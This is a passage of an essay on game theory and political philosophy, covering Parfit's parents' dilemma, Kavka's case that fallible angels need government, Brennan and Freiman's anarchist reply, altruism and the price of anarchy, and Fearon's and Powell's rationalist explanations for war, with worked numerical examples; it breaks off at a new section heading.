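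If the two parents could talk, each could promise to help the other's child on condition that the other promised the same. Parfit points out that this promise would be the best thing each could do for their own child, so ordinary morality would recommend it. The dilemma therefore depends on the parents being unable to talk to each other or to trust each other's word. Parfit also concludes that a morality which tells people to put their own children first defeats itself and needs revising. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, disputes his claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms. Their disagreement is about what parents ought to do, and it does not change the table.

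### Two causes instead of two children

The two officials from the budget dispute have no personal attachment like love for one's own child, which a sceptic might call merely an indirect form of selfishness. Suppose the clinics official has an unused building with classrooms, which would do 1 unit of good as a clinic or 2 as a school. The schools official has an unused building with consulting rooms, which would do 1 unit of good as a school or 2 as a clinic.

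| | Schools official opens a school | Schools official opens a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinics official opens a clinic** | clinics 1, schools 1 | clinics 3, schools 0 |
| **Clinics official opens a school** | clinics 0, schools 3 | clinics 2, schools 2 |

The numbers are the same as in the parents' case. If each official cares only about their own cause, each keeps the building for it, and both causes get 1 instead of 2. Both officials are impartial in the ordinary sense, since they treat strangers and friends alike, but they disagree about which kind of help matters. A swap would solve the problem if each could trust the other to hand over the building.

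Parfit's account of the problem covers this case. He says such dilemmas can arise when a moral theory gives different people different aims, success depends partly on what others do, and one person's choice does not affect the others'. The aims need not concern anyone's family. As with the lobbying, a shared aim would remove the dilemma.

### Kavka's uncompromising angels

Honest parents can escape their dilemma by exchanging promises, because both prefer the result. In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, a reply to Madison's remark about angels, Kavka (1995) considers people who might refuse to promise, or might break a promise on principle. His morally perfect people have no bad motives, but they are fallible. They can disagree honestly about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means or how a principle applies to a particular case.

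Some unselfish people value agreement above everything else. Kavka compares them to Caspar Milquetoast, a comic-strip character whose main goal is to avoid a quarrel. Others put some principle above agreement. Kavka calls people who will settle a dispute only on their own terms *uncompromisers*. He argues that they would gradually replace the compromisers.

Kavka assumes that people tend to adopt dispositions that work. Compromisers may change their ways after losing often enough, and newcomers may imitate those who usually win. Successful people may also control more of the resources for teaching the young. He holds that there is more than one way to be a good person, so newcomers can take up a successful disposition without acting wrongly, and the angels do not become wicked in the process.

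As an invented example, suppose people meet at random and dispute something worth 100. The table gives the payoff to the person in the left-hand column.

| | Against a compromiser | Against an uncompromiser |
|---|---|---|
| **Compromiser** | 50 | 0 |
| **Uncompromiser** | 100 | 10 |

The numbers measure how closely a dispute's outcome matches a person's principles, not how much the person profits, so 100 is a complete moral victory. Two people who refuse to compromise get only 10 each because their quarrel drags on and damages what both care about.

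Let *u* be the fraction of people who are uncompromisers. A compromiser gets 50(1 − *u*) on average, and an uncompromiser gets 100(1 − *u*) + 10*u*, or 100 − 90*u*. The uncompromiser gets 50 − 40*u* more, which is always at least 10. Uncompromisers therefore spread until they make up the whole population, and the average payoff falls from 50 to 10. Everyone now advances their principles less than they would if everyone compromised, although nobody has become selfish.

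The result depends on Kavka's assumption that a person's strategy affects neither how many disputes they have nor whom they have them with. If compromisers could instead recognise uncompromisers and walk away, leaving each side with 10, a compromiser would average 50 − 40*u* and an uncompromiser would always get 10. Compromisers would then do better as long as there were other compromisers to deal with. People can walk away from a business partner more easily than from a neighbour who shares their river.

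Kavka also considers *avengers*, who compromise with people who compromise but retaliate against those who don't. His compromisers, uncompromisers and avengers correspond to the suckers, cheats and grudgers in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Suppose only avengers and uncompromisers remain. When two avengers meet, they get 50 each. When an avenger meets an uncompromiser, the avenger gets 5 and the uncompromiser gets 15.

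If a fraction *a* of the people are avengers, an avenger averages 50*a* + 5(1 − *a*), or 5 + 45*a*. An uncompromiser averages 15*a* + 10(1 − *a*), or 10 + 5*a*. Avengers do better when 40*a* is greater than 5, which means when they are more than one eighth of the population. If a tenth of the people are avengers, an avenger averages 9.5 and an uncompromiser 10.5, so the avengers decline. If a fifth are avengers, the averages are 14 and 11, so the avengers spread until they replace the uncompromisers.

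There are therefore two stable states, one in which almost everyone is an avenger and gets 50, and one in which almost everyone is an uncompromiser and gets 10. The same people with the same values could end up in either, depending on how many avengers there were at the start. The peaceful state can also break down. An ordinary compromiser among avengers gets 50 too, so compromisers can become more common without anyone noticing. Once they exceed seven seventeenths of the population, about 41 percent, a new uncompromiser does better than everybody else. If few enough avengers remain by then, the population can return to deadlock. Kavka notes that a population might switch between the two states over the very long run.

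Kavka's remedy is a government, by which he means a group that claims the sole right to use coercion and has enough power to maintain that claim. Suppose it takes 60 from anyone who refuses to compromise. Compromising is then better whatever the other person does, because it gets you 50 instead of 40 if he compromises and 0 instead of −50 if he refuses. Someone willing to ruin himself for a principle might ignore the penalty, but such a government can also defeat those who resist it, so resisting would not advance the principle. Kavka admits that people may still resist if they misjudge the government's strength.

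### Brennan and Freiman's reply

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, argue that a large society of people without moral failings would not need a state. They accept Kavka's fallible angels and look for ways such people could settle their disputes without coercion. They could have denied that such people ever disagree, on the grounds that morally perfect people might never act wrongly, even blamelessly, but they set this reply aside because it would make their job too easy. An example of blameless wrongdoing might be giving a thirsty stranger a bottle marked "water" that turns out to hold poison.

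One way to settle such a conflict is for one side to pay the other. Suppose your neighbour's woodworking disturbs your naps, and she would be almost as happy painting. If quiet is worth 30 to you and woodworking is worth 20 more to her than painting, any payment between 20 and 30 leaves you both better off. If woodworking is worth 40 more to her, she will turn down any payment you would be willing to make. If you object that people on other streets get quiet free, Brennan and Freiman reply that your neighbour could object just as fairly if a state made her stop while other woodworkers carried on. Payment suits this dispute because neither of you thinks the other is doing anything wrong. Someone who believes that a neighbour is beating his children will not accept money to let him continue.

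The ten parents need a different arrangement to get their well. John Rawls thought that even just people need enforced rules, because they will contribute to a common project only if they can be sure that others will too. Brennan and Freiman suggest a contract that returns each contribution with a bonus if too few people contribute. Suppose the well goes ahead only if all ten parents pledge. My pledge raises my child's benefit from 1 to 2 if the other nine pledge, and gets me my money back with a bonus if they don't. Either way, I do better by pledging. The same is true of everyone, so all ten pledge and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. With a lower threshold, a parent might hold back in the hope that enough others would pledge. Brennan and Freiman answer that just people do not want to take advantage of each other.

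For honest disagreements they propose private arbitration. For example, when baseball players and their teams disagree about a fair salary, each side presents its case to a panel that decides between them. Morally perfect people should be even more willing to accept such a decision. Kavka had already answered this proposal in a note. If people are free to ignore the arbitrators, those who rank some other value above agreement and promise-keeping will either refuse to promise compliance or break the promise when that value is at stake. If someone forces them to comply, there is in effect a government.

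Brennan and Freiman doubt that people who behave like this could be morally perfect. An angel who learned that others had to threaten him with violence to restrain him ought to conclude that he was behaving badly, and stop. Kavka's argument works only if it is permissible both for good people to fight over their principles and for other good people to set up a state to stop them. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives an example that would meet both conditions and argues that no less bizarre example would. In it, the comic-book villain Thanos makes 95 percent of people believe that everyone else is a murderer whom they must kill at once. They are blameless for the belief, and the other 5 percent can stop the slaughter only by organising a state.

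This objection works well against someone who refuses every concession. Such a person looks more arrogant than perfect, especially if he knows that equally careful people disagree with him. But a person can be willing to compromise on almost everything and still refuse to hand over a refugee to people who will kill her, even after promising to accept an arbitrator's ruling. Many of us would think better of him for refusing. Suppose his neighbour believes that sheltering her will lead an army to attack the village, and that saving the village matters more. Both men may be free of vice, the situation is not bizarre, and neither payment nor arbitration is likely to satisfy them both.

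Brennan and Freiman also argue that a state would give uncompromising people something new to fight over. They imagine a Social Justice Party beating an Honored Tradition Party in an election. If the losers accept the result, it is unclear why they would not have accepted a vote held without a state. If they care more about their principles than about peace, they may fight over the election. Each side also has reason to seek control of the state whatever the other does. Supporters of secular schooling, for instance, can impose it if their opponents stay out of politics, and must defend themselves if their opponents don't. The two officials who both lobbied the treasury were in the same position. Without a central power to control, each side might keep to its own schools.

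The argument about elections overlooks that a losing party may obey a state because it expects the state to make the winners obey when they lose. A private vote offers no such guarantee. But factions can also fight for control of a state, as they fought for the crown in the French wars of religion. Brennan and Freiman concede that it is speculative to say a state would make moral conflict worse, but they think it is just as speculative to say a state would reduce it. Given this tie, they side with anarchism because coercion is wrong unless there is a good reason for it.

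Kavka's case for a state is therefore incomplete. It requires blameless people who are stubborn enough to defy an arbitrator but not stubborn enough to fight for control of the government. His claim that good people would continue to disagree is much easier to defend. Brennan and Freiman accept it for the sake of argument, and payments, arbitrators and elections would all be pointless if people never wanted different things.

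### When concern for everyone makes things worse

Kavka's angels disagree about what is right, but even people who agree completely and care only about the total good can do badly if they act separately. Suppose ten charities share an office that costs 1,000 a year, although an office costing 10 would hold them all. If one charity moved alone, it would pay 10 instead of its 100 share, but the other nine would still have to pay the 1,000, so the total would rise to 1,010. A charity that cared only about the total would therefore stay, whereas one that cared only about its own budget would leave, and the others would soon follow.

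The charities all want to keep their combined spending as low as possible, so their desires do not conflict. A single meeting would solve their problem, which is *miscoordination*, meaning that each aims at an acceptable outcome but their choices do not fit together.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, measure how bad such outcomes can get. Each player tries to minimise (1 − *α*) times their own cost plus *α* times everyone's total cost, where *α* is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for an entirely altruistic one. In an *equilibrium*, no player can lower this sum by changing only their own choice. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When *n* players share costs as the charities do, the price of anarchy is *n*/(1 − *α*), so it has no upper limit for entirely altruistic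 players.

They also study *congestion games*, in which players choose among sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and each resource costs more to use when more players use it. In a linear congestion game the cost rises in a straight line with the number of users. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had proved an upper limit on the price of anarchy when all players are equally altruistic, and Chen and colleagues gave a simple example that reaches it. The worst case is exactly

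(5 + 4*α*)/(2 + *α*).

This rises from 2.5 when everyone is selfish to 2.8 when *α* is one half and 3 when everyone is entirely altruistic, so more altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse.

Their example for complete altruists has three drivers, three bridges and three lanes. Each driver on a bridge pays an amount equal to twice the number of drivers using it, and each driver on a lane pays an amount equal to the number of drivers using it.

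| Driver | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bridge A, lane A | bridges B and C, lane B |
| 2 | bridge B, lane B | bridges A and C, lane C |
| 3 | bridge C, lane C | bridges A and B, lane A |

If all three take their short routes, nobody shares a bridge or a lane, so each driver pays 3 and the total is 9. If all three take their detours, each bridge carries two drivers, so each driver pays 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27.

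Suppose that everyone is on a detour and driver 1 considers switching. Bridge A would then carry three drivers and lane A two, so driver 1 would pay 8 instead of 9. Driver 2 would still pay 9, and driver 3 would pay 10 instead of 9. A selfish driver 1 switches to save 1. Driver 2 can then cut his cost from 9 to 5 by switching, and driver 3 can then cut hers from 10 to 3, so selfish drivers reach the best outcome. But an altruistic driver 1 sees that the total would still be 27 and has no reason to switch. If all three drivers think this way, they can stay on their detours forever, at three times the necessary cost.

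Altruism does harm here because reaching the best outcome starts with a step that hurts someone else, and altruistic drivers give full weight to that harm, which selfish drivers ignore. For the same reason, altruists are less likely to abandon a good arrangement for their own benefit. Chen and colleagues show that the total cost in the best equilibrium of a linear congestion game is at most 2/(1 + *α*) times the lowest possible, where *α* ranges from 0 for selfish players to 1 for complete altruists. This limit falls from 2 to 1 as *α* rises, so complete altruists always have an equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost, though they may fail to reach it.

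The bad equilibrium is also easy to upset. Driver 1 is indifferent between the two routes, and if he switched, the altruistic drivers 2 and 3 would follow, because their moves would cut the total to 21 and then to 9. According to *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026), every agent is indifferent in this way in games that reach the worst-case price of anarchy. Real drivers who reached the formula's limit would therefore probably not stay there for long.

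Sometimes concern for everyone improves even the worst equilibrium. Suppose two drivers can each take either of two roads. The first always takes 2 minutes, and the second takes each driver as many minutes as there are drivers on it. If both take the second road, each spends 2 minutes, for a total of 4. Neither would save time by switching, so selfish drivers can remain there. An altruistic driver would switch to the first road, because the other driver would then spend only 1 minute and the total would fall to 3. When all players choose one resource each from the same set, and each resource's delay is a linear function of its number of users, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + *α*), which falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for complete altruists. In these simpler games, moving one player can improve any arrangement that is not the best possible, so altruists do not get stuck in a worse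 one.

Altruists can also make things worse in a population that includes selfish people. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study large populations in which everyone either cooperates or defects. Altruists choose whichever action would raise average welfare, given what everyone else is doing. They prove that two conditions are necessary for altruists to leave the population worse off than selfish people would. Welfare must be a convex function of the share of people who cooperate, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and there must be enough altruists.

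One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma with *T* = 22, *R* = 21, *P* = 20 and *S* = 1. If a share *u* of the population cooperates, average welfare is 18*u*² − 17*u* + 20. This is 20 if nobody cooperates and 21 if everybody does, but it drops to about 16 when 47 percent cooperate, because cooperators who meet defectors get only 1. Selfish people all defect and get 20. If at least 47 percent of the population are altruists, they can settle at this minimum, 20 percent below the selfish result, because a very small change in the share who cooperate makes almost no difference to welfare there. If they tried a slightly larger change, they would see that they could do better.

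Parfit's parents care about some people and not others, which can lead to worse outcomes than either selfishness or concern for everyone. In *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (2019), Han, Soloviev and Wang study players who care equally about every member of their own group and not at all about anyone else. They compare the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium, and the table shows how many times worse the equilibrium can be.

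| Game | Selfish players | Players who care about everyone | Players who care about their own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing routes in a network with linear costs | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Choosing between two social circles | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dividing effort among relationships, with additive rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The social circles example shows how group loyalty does this. Suppose two people from each of two villages have to choose between two clubs, and friends benefit from each other only if they join the same club. Each person has one friend from their own village, whose company is worth 1 to them, and one from the other village, whose company is worth 2. The benefits add up to 12 if all four join the same club, but only 4 if each village keeps to its own.

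Suppose the villages have separate clubs and one villager considers joining the other one. She would gain 2 from joining her friend there and lose 1 from leaving her friend at home, so a selfish villager would switch. A villager who cared about everyone would switch too, because her new clubmate would gain 2 and her friend at home would lose only 1. But if she cares equally about herself and her friend at home, and not about outsiders, her net gain of 1 is canceled by his loss of 1. Neither she nor anyone else then has a reason to leave, so the villages can remain in separate clubs, with all four people getting a third of the benefits they could have had.

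Han and colleagues generally assume that members of a group cannot coordinate their choices, which they think is realistic for large political and religious groups. But in some of the games about dividing effort among relationships, they found that bad equilibria can persist even when members of the same group coordinate.

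## From 1995: why rational parties fight when a deal would serve both better

Most of the altruists stuck in a bad arrangement, such as the ten charities in their expensive office, could have escaped by talking to each other. Governments usually talk before they go to war, but some fight anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why. War destroys lives and wealth, so whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to adopt it at the start.

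Two familiar explanations for war are that leaders are irrational, and that they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought both were important but set them aside to ask whether two sides could still fight if each acted as a single rational agent and bore its own losses.

Two explanations that many scholars accepted don't show why rational states would fight instead of making a deal. One is that states fight because no government stands above them to prevent it. This explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose something so destructive. The other is that war is rational when each side expects to gain more from it than it loses. But each side would do better with a settlement that gave it the same gains without the losses from fighting.

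### The bargaining range

Suppose the two officials can either agree on how to split their budget of 100 or run rival public campaigns, with the winner taking all of it. The clinics official would win with probability 0.6. A campaign costs each cause 10 from money it already has. On average, campaigning is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the clinics official and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the schools official.

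The officials expect a total of 80 if they fight and have 100 to share if they don't. The clinics official would rather settle than fight if clinics get more than 50. The schools official would rather settle if schools get more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for clinics. Both therefore prefer any split that gives clinics between 50 and 70 to fighting, and these splits make up the *bargaining range*.

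More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let the first side win a fight with probability *p*, and let fighting cost the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*₁ to the first side and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to the second. Both prefer a deal that gives the first side a share *x* if

*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂.

This range is as wide as the total cost of fighting, *c*₁ + *c*₂, unless one end would fall below 0 or above 1. Higher costs of fighting therefore leave more room for a deal.

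This calculation doesn't depend on the officials being selfish. They want the money for sick people and schoolchildren, but the range would be the same if they wanted to spend it on themselves. Their desires still conflict inside the range. The clinics official would like a split close to 70–30 and the schools official one close to 50–50, though both would prefer either split to a fight.

Fearon's proof requires three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know what it is. Neither can like gambling with the stakes, so each must find half the prize at least as good as an even chance of all or nothing. If they dislike risk, the range gets wider. Fearon says a leader who preferred the gamble would be like a compulsive gambler, and suggests Hitler as a possible example. Finally, the sides must be able to divide the prize as finely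 as they like.

### Private information

Sometimes both sides expect to win. If each official put their own chance of victory at 0.8, each would expect 70 from a campaign, and no split of 100 could give both that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength.

Fearon replies that two fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must have *private information*, facts about its own strength or resolve that the other side does not know. If they shared what they knew, they could agree on the odds and find a deal. A good explanation of war therefore has to include what stops them from sharing.

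Suppose the clinics official makes one final offer, which the schools official must accept or fight. Both know that clinics would win a campaign with probability 0.6 and that the campaign would cost clinics 10. But only the schools official knows what it would cost schools. If the cost is 5, fighting is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to the schools official. If the cost is 30, fighting is worth only 10.

The schools official will accept an offer of 35 whether their cost of fighting is 5 or 30, which leaves 65 for clinics. (An official who is indifferent between accepting and fighting accepts.) If the offer is 10, the schools official accepts it at a cost of 30, which leaves 90 for clinics, but refuses it at a cost of 5, which leads to a fight worth 50 to the clinics official. Any offer between 10 and 35 is worse for the clinics official than an offer of 10, because a schools official with a cost of 5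 would still refuse it and one with a cost of 30 would have accepted less.

Let *q* be the probability that the cost is 30. On average, the low offer is worth 90*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 + 40*q*, to the clinics official. This is more than 65 if *q* is greater than 0.375. If *q* is one half, the low offer is worth 70, so the clinics official makes it and accepts an even chance of a fight. When a fight happens, any split that gave clinics between 50 and 65 would have been better for both officials. The clinics official still made no mistake, because the low offer was the better bet given what they knew.

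The clinics official would be more careful if fighting cost clinics more. If a campaign cost them 40, a fight would be worth only 20, and the low offer would be the better choice only if *q* were above about 0.64. Fearon proves that under fairly general conditions, the side making the demand will run some risk of war unless its own costs are high enough. The officials agree about who would probably win, so the example also shows that Blainey was wrong to think wars require disagreement about relative strength.

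The clinics official could ask what a campaign would cost schools. A schools official with a cost of 5 would say 5. But one with a cost of 30 would also say 5, because the lie would raise the offer from 10 to 35 if the clinics official believed it. The answer is the same in both cases, so the clinics official learns nothing and makes the same offer as before. Fearon proves more generally that free announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the side making the demand does not choose it at random.

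A warning is more convincing if a government must sacrifice or risk something to give it. The government can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign an alliance, send forces abroad or make a public promise that its leaders would be ashamed to break. But the warning must be one that a government unwilling to fight would be afraid to give. Mobilising an army is such a warning because it might start a war. To prove that it is serious, a rational government may therefore have to risk a war that nobody wants.

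### Bluffing in 1914 and secrecy in 1904

Fearon finds this problem in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

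The Germans hid information too. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how strongly it supported Austria's plans and pretended to accept a British proposal for a peace conference. For the same reason, he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do if war came. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

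Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the private information was about military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. It repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar saw no need to concede much to a country he thought was weaker.

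Japan might have got a better deal by convincing the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, because Japan could have been bluffing. Some of Japan's strength also depended on secrecy, since revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

A government may also fight to influence what others believe about it. If a country gives way in one dispute, its other rivals may conclude that it will give way to them as well. Fearon notes that some people explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way. He adds that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens may fight a losing war to show they are hard to subdue.

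These cases make the mechanism plausible, but Fearon also raises a problem with it. If private information about strength mattered much, a rational leader who met an unexpectedly stubborn opponent would sometimes conclude that the opponent was stronger than it looked. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in an international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. He concludes that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from private information.

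In laboratory experiments, people with private information fight less than theory predicts. In *The Compromise Game*, Palfrey and Carrillo (2009) gave each player a strength that only that player knew. If either player chose to fight, the stronger got a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both chose to compromise, each got a payoff in between.

In theory, everyone should fight. A player's choice matters only when the other player compromises, since otherwise there is a fight anyway. Suppose that only players with a strength below 50 out of 100 compromise. A player with a strength of 49 would beat nearly every opponent who compromises, so they should fight. Once the players near 49 fight, those near 48 should too, and so on down to the weakest. But Palfrey and Carrillo observed frequent compromise. Participants fought more when compromise paid less, and those who moved second fought more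 than those who moved first.

### Commitment problems

Private information is a poor explanation of long wars, because fighting is a good way to learn how strong the enemy is. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do, yet some keep fighting for another decade.

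Powell also doubts that uncertainty explains why Britain went to war in 1939. British leaders were very uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, and they made a series of concessions hoping to satisfy him. They became more willing to fight as they learned more about his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Hitler still hoped that Britain would stay out when he attacked Poland, so uncertainty may have affected when the war began. But Powell argues that the two countries would eventually have fought even if each had fully understood the other.

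Two sides with no secrets can fight because of a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both prefer to fighting fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Suppose the officials must divide a budget of 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner gets both budgets. Fighting would cost each side 10, and the clinics official would win with probability 0.6. Next year that probability will fall to 0.1, and the schools official will make the final offer. Both officials know all of this.

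Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to the clinics official and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to the schools official. If they don't fight now, a fight next year will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to the clinics official, who will then have to accept an offer of nothing. The clinics official therefore fights, because the most that clinics can get from peace is this year's entire budget of 100, which is less than 110.

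Both officials would prefer to give clinics 120 over the two years and schools 80. The schools official would have to let clinics have all of this year's budget and 20 of next year's. The schools official would gladly promise that today, because 80 is better than 70. But the clinics official can foresee that next year the schools official could keep the 20 for schools without fear of a fight, and would have every reason to do so.

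Neither official is greedy, mistaken or uncertain about the other's motives. Like the declining states Fearon describes, the clinics official fears the peace that the weaker side will have to accept, not an attack next year. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for not being attacked, but nobody could have made it keep the promise once it was stronger. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

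A smaller drop in the clinics official's chance of winning would not lead to a fight. If it fell only to 0.3, a fight next year would still be worth 20, so the schools official would have to offer clinics at least 20. Peace would then be worth up to 120 to the clinics official. Peace and fighting break even at 0.2, where both are worth 110.

The outcome also depends on who makes the final offer in next year's bargaining. At the original odds of 0.1, a fight next year would be worth 80 to the schools official. If the clinics official made the final offer, clinics could therefore keep 20, and the officials would not need to fight now. But if fighting is cheap enough, peace breaks down whoever makes the offer. Powell proves that this must happen when the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting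 now. In the example, that amount grows by 10, from 70 to 80, and the surplus is 20. If a campaign cost each side only 4, the surplus would be 8, and the officials would fight.

The prospect of future budgets makes fighting more attractive here, whereas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the prospect of future rounds can help people cooperate. If next year's budget will exist only with probability *s*, fighting now is worth 50 + 60*s* to the clinics official, and peace is still worth at most 100. Fighting is better only if *s* is greater than five sixths. An official who was sure that next year's budget would exist would therefore fight, but would settle for peace if it might well be cancelled.

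### Striking first and giving up ground

Power can also shift because one side waits. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

The officials would be in this position if launching a campaign first raised a side's chance of winning by 0.15. Striking first would then give the clinics official a 0.75 chance of winning, worth 65, and the schools official a 0.55 chance, worth 45. Those values add up to 110, so no split of 100 can match both. Whatever the split, at least one official would want to attack even if sure that the other would wait, whereas the two village guardians in the discussion of Hobbes would each have waited with that assurance.

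Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. A smaller advantage only narrows the range of deals that both sides would keep, which leaves less room for error when the sides are also bluffing.

A concession can shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth much less than a war, but the Finns feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. They refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Fearon says that the commitment problem may have contributed to this war, and that private information also caused difficulties.

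Giving up ground need not lead to war if each piece makes only a small difference to who would win. The stronger side can then take a little at a time, without ever asking for enough to make the other fight. The danger is a concession such as a mountain pass, which greatly improves the other side's chance of winning. Powell calculates how large that improvement must be to cause war if the side giving up the land also makes the offers, and both sides care a great deal about the future. If war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, the concession must raise the other side's chance of winning by more than a quarter.

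Powell therefore treats all these cases as one problem, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side cannot buy off the declining one. The same problem can arise inside a country. If winning a war would help a governing party stay in office, it may prefer a large share of what is left after the war to a small share of what a peaceful settlement would bring. Its domestic opponents would gain from peace and could offer to compensate it, but they could not guarantee that they would keep that promise once in power.

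If both sides fear a broken promise, it is less obvious why they ever stop fighting. In the officials' example one fight settles everything, but a real war seldom does. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended before either side had won a total military victory. In their model, each side is tempted to launch a surprise attack, and peace lasts only if the victim would fight back long enough to make the attack a bad idea. At first nobody believes the victim would, because both sides want to settle as soon as they can. Each battle destroys some of the resources a surprise attacker could win, so the threat needed to prevent an attack eventually becomes believable. By then the losses from the war may be greater than the prize was worth.

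### Prizes that the sides cannot divide

Suppose the officials are disputing a building worth 100 to each of them but useless if split. A fight is still worth 50 to the clinics official and 30 to the schools official, but every peaceful outcome gives one of them nothing, so that official would do better to fight. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but doubted it often did. States can usually add money or another issue to the deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

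The sides can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. However, Fearon supposes that nobody thought of letting the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns as king in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. This was possible in principle, but it would have broken too many customs to work in practice. Similarly, nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for eighteenth-century princes.

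Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. A war over something indivisible is a lottery in which both sides also suffer losses from fighting, so both would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no war. If the officials draw lots for the building, with a 0.6 chance for clinics, the draw is worth 60 to the clinics official and 40 to the schools official, which is 10 more for each than they would expect from a fight. The same argument applies to leaders who enjoy a gamble, since they can gamble without a war.

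After the draw, accepting a loss is worth 0 to either official, while fighting is still worth 30 to the schools official and 50 to the clinics official. The loser will fight unless somebody can enforce the result, so the officials again face a commitment problem. Powell compares this to two firms that would both save money by sending a dispute to arbitration instead of court, but only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

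Powell's argument is convincing for agents who care only about who gets the building. It is weaker for people who care how the decision is made. Some people would refuse to draw lots for a holy place because they would find it insulting, and researchers have since studied this kind of refusal under the term "sacred values".

### Can every side expect more from compromise?

The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan argued about this in 2009, without the mathematics. In *Prefer Peace*, Hanson complained that people admire those who take sides and win far more than those who make peace. He claimed that in intellectual and political disputes, as well as wars, every side can expect to get more of what it wants from compromise than from all-out conflict.

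Caplan (2009) called this wishful thinking. He replied that some people surely have a comparative advantage in conflict, or at least expect to have one, and that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight.

An advantage in fighting does not by itself remove the bargaining range. If the clinics official would win with probability 0.95, a fight is worth 85 to the clinics official and −5 to the schools official. Both would then prefer any split that gives clinics between 85 and 100. A strong fighter can expect a better deal, but still gains more by accepting it than by fighting. One of Caplan's readers asked what a compromise between European settlers and Native Americans would have looked like. Another answered that it would have been very lopsided, but that Native Americans would have been better off giving up most of their land if they had a guarantee of keeping the rest. The main difficulty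 was providing that guarantee.

In a reply he added to his post, Hanson conceded that people can't always enforce deals, that showing interest in a deal may send the wrong signal, and that one may have to threaten conflict to get the best terms. He still insisted that for each conflict there is some deal that every party would prefer. His concessions largely describe commitment problems and private information. They also show why his original claim was too strong, because a party can't always expect to get a deal that would be better if it held.

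His remaining claim also has exceptions. Suppose the clinics official enjoys campaigning so much that a campaign brings a benefit of 15, after all expenses, instead of a cost of 10. A fight is then worth 75 to the clinics official and 30 to the schools official. These add up to 105, so no split of 100 can give both officials as much as a fight would. Fearon explicitly excludes states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Caplan's willing combatant is a problem for the claim if the combatant wants the fight itself, and not only what fighting might win.

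### When peace costs more than war

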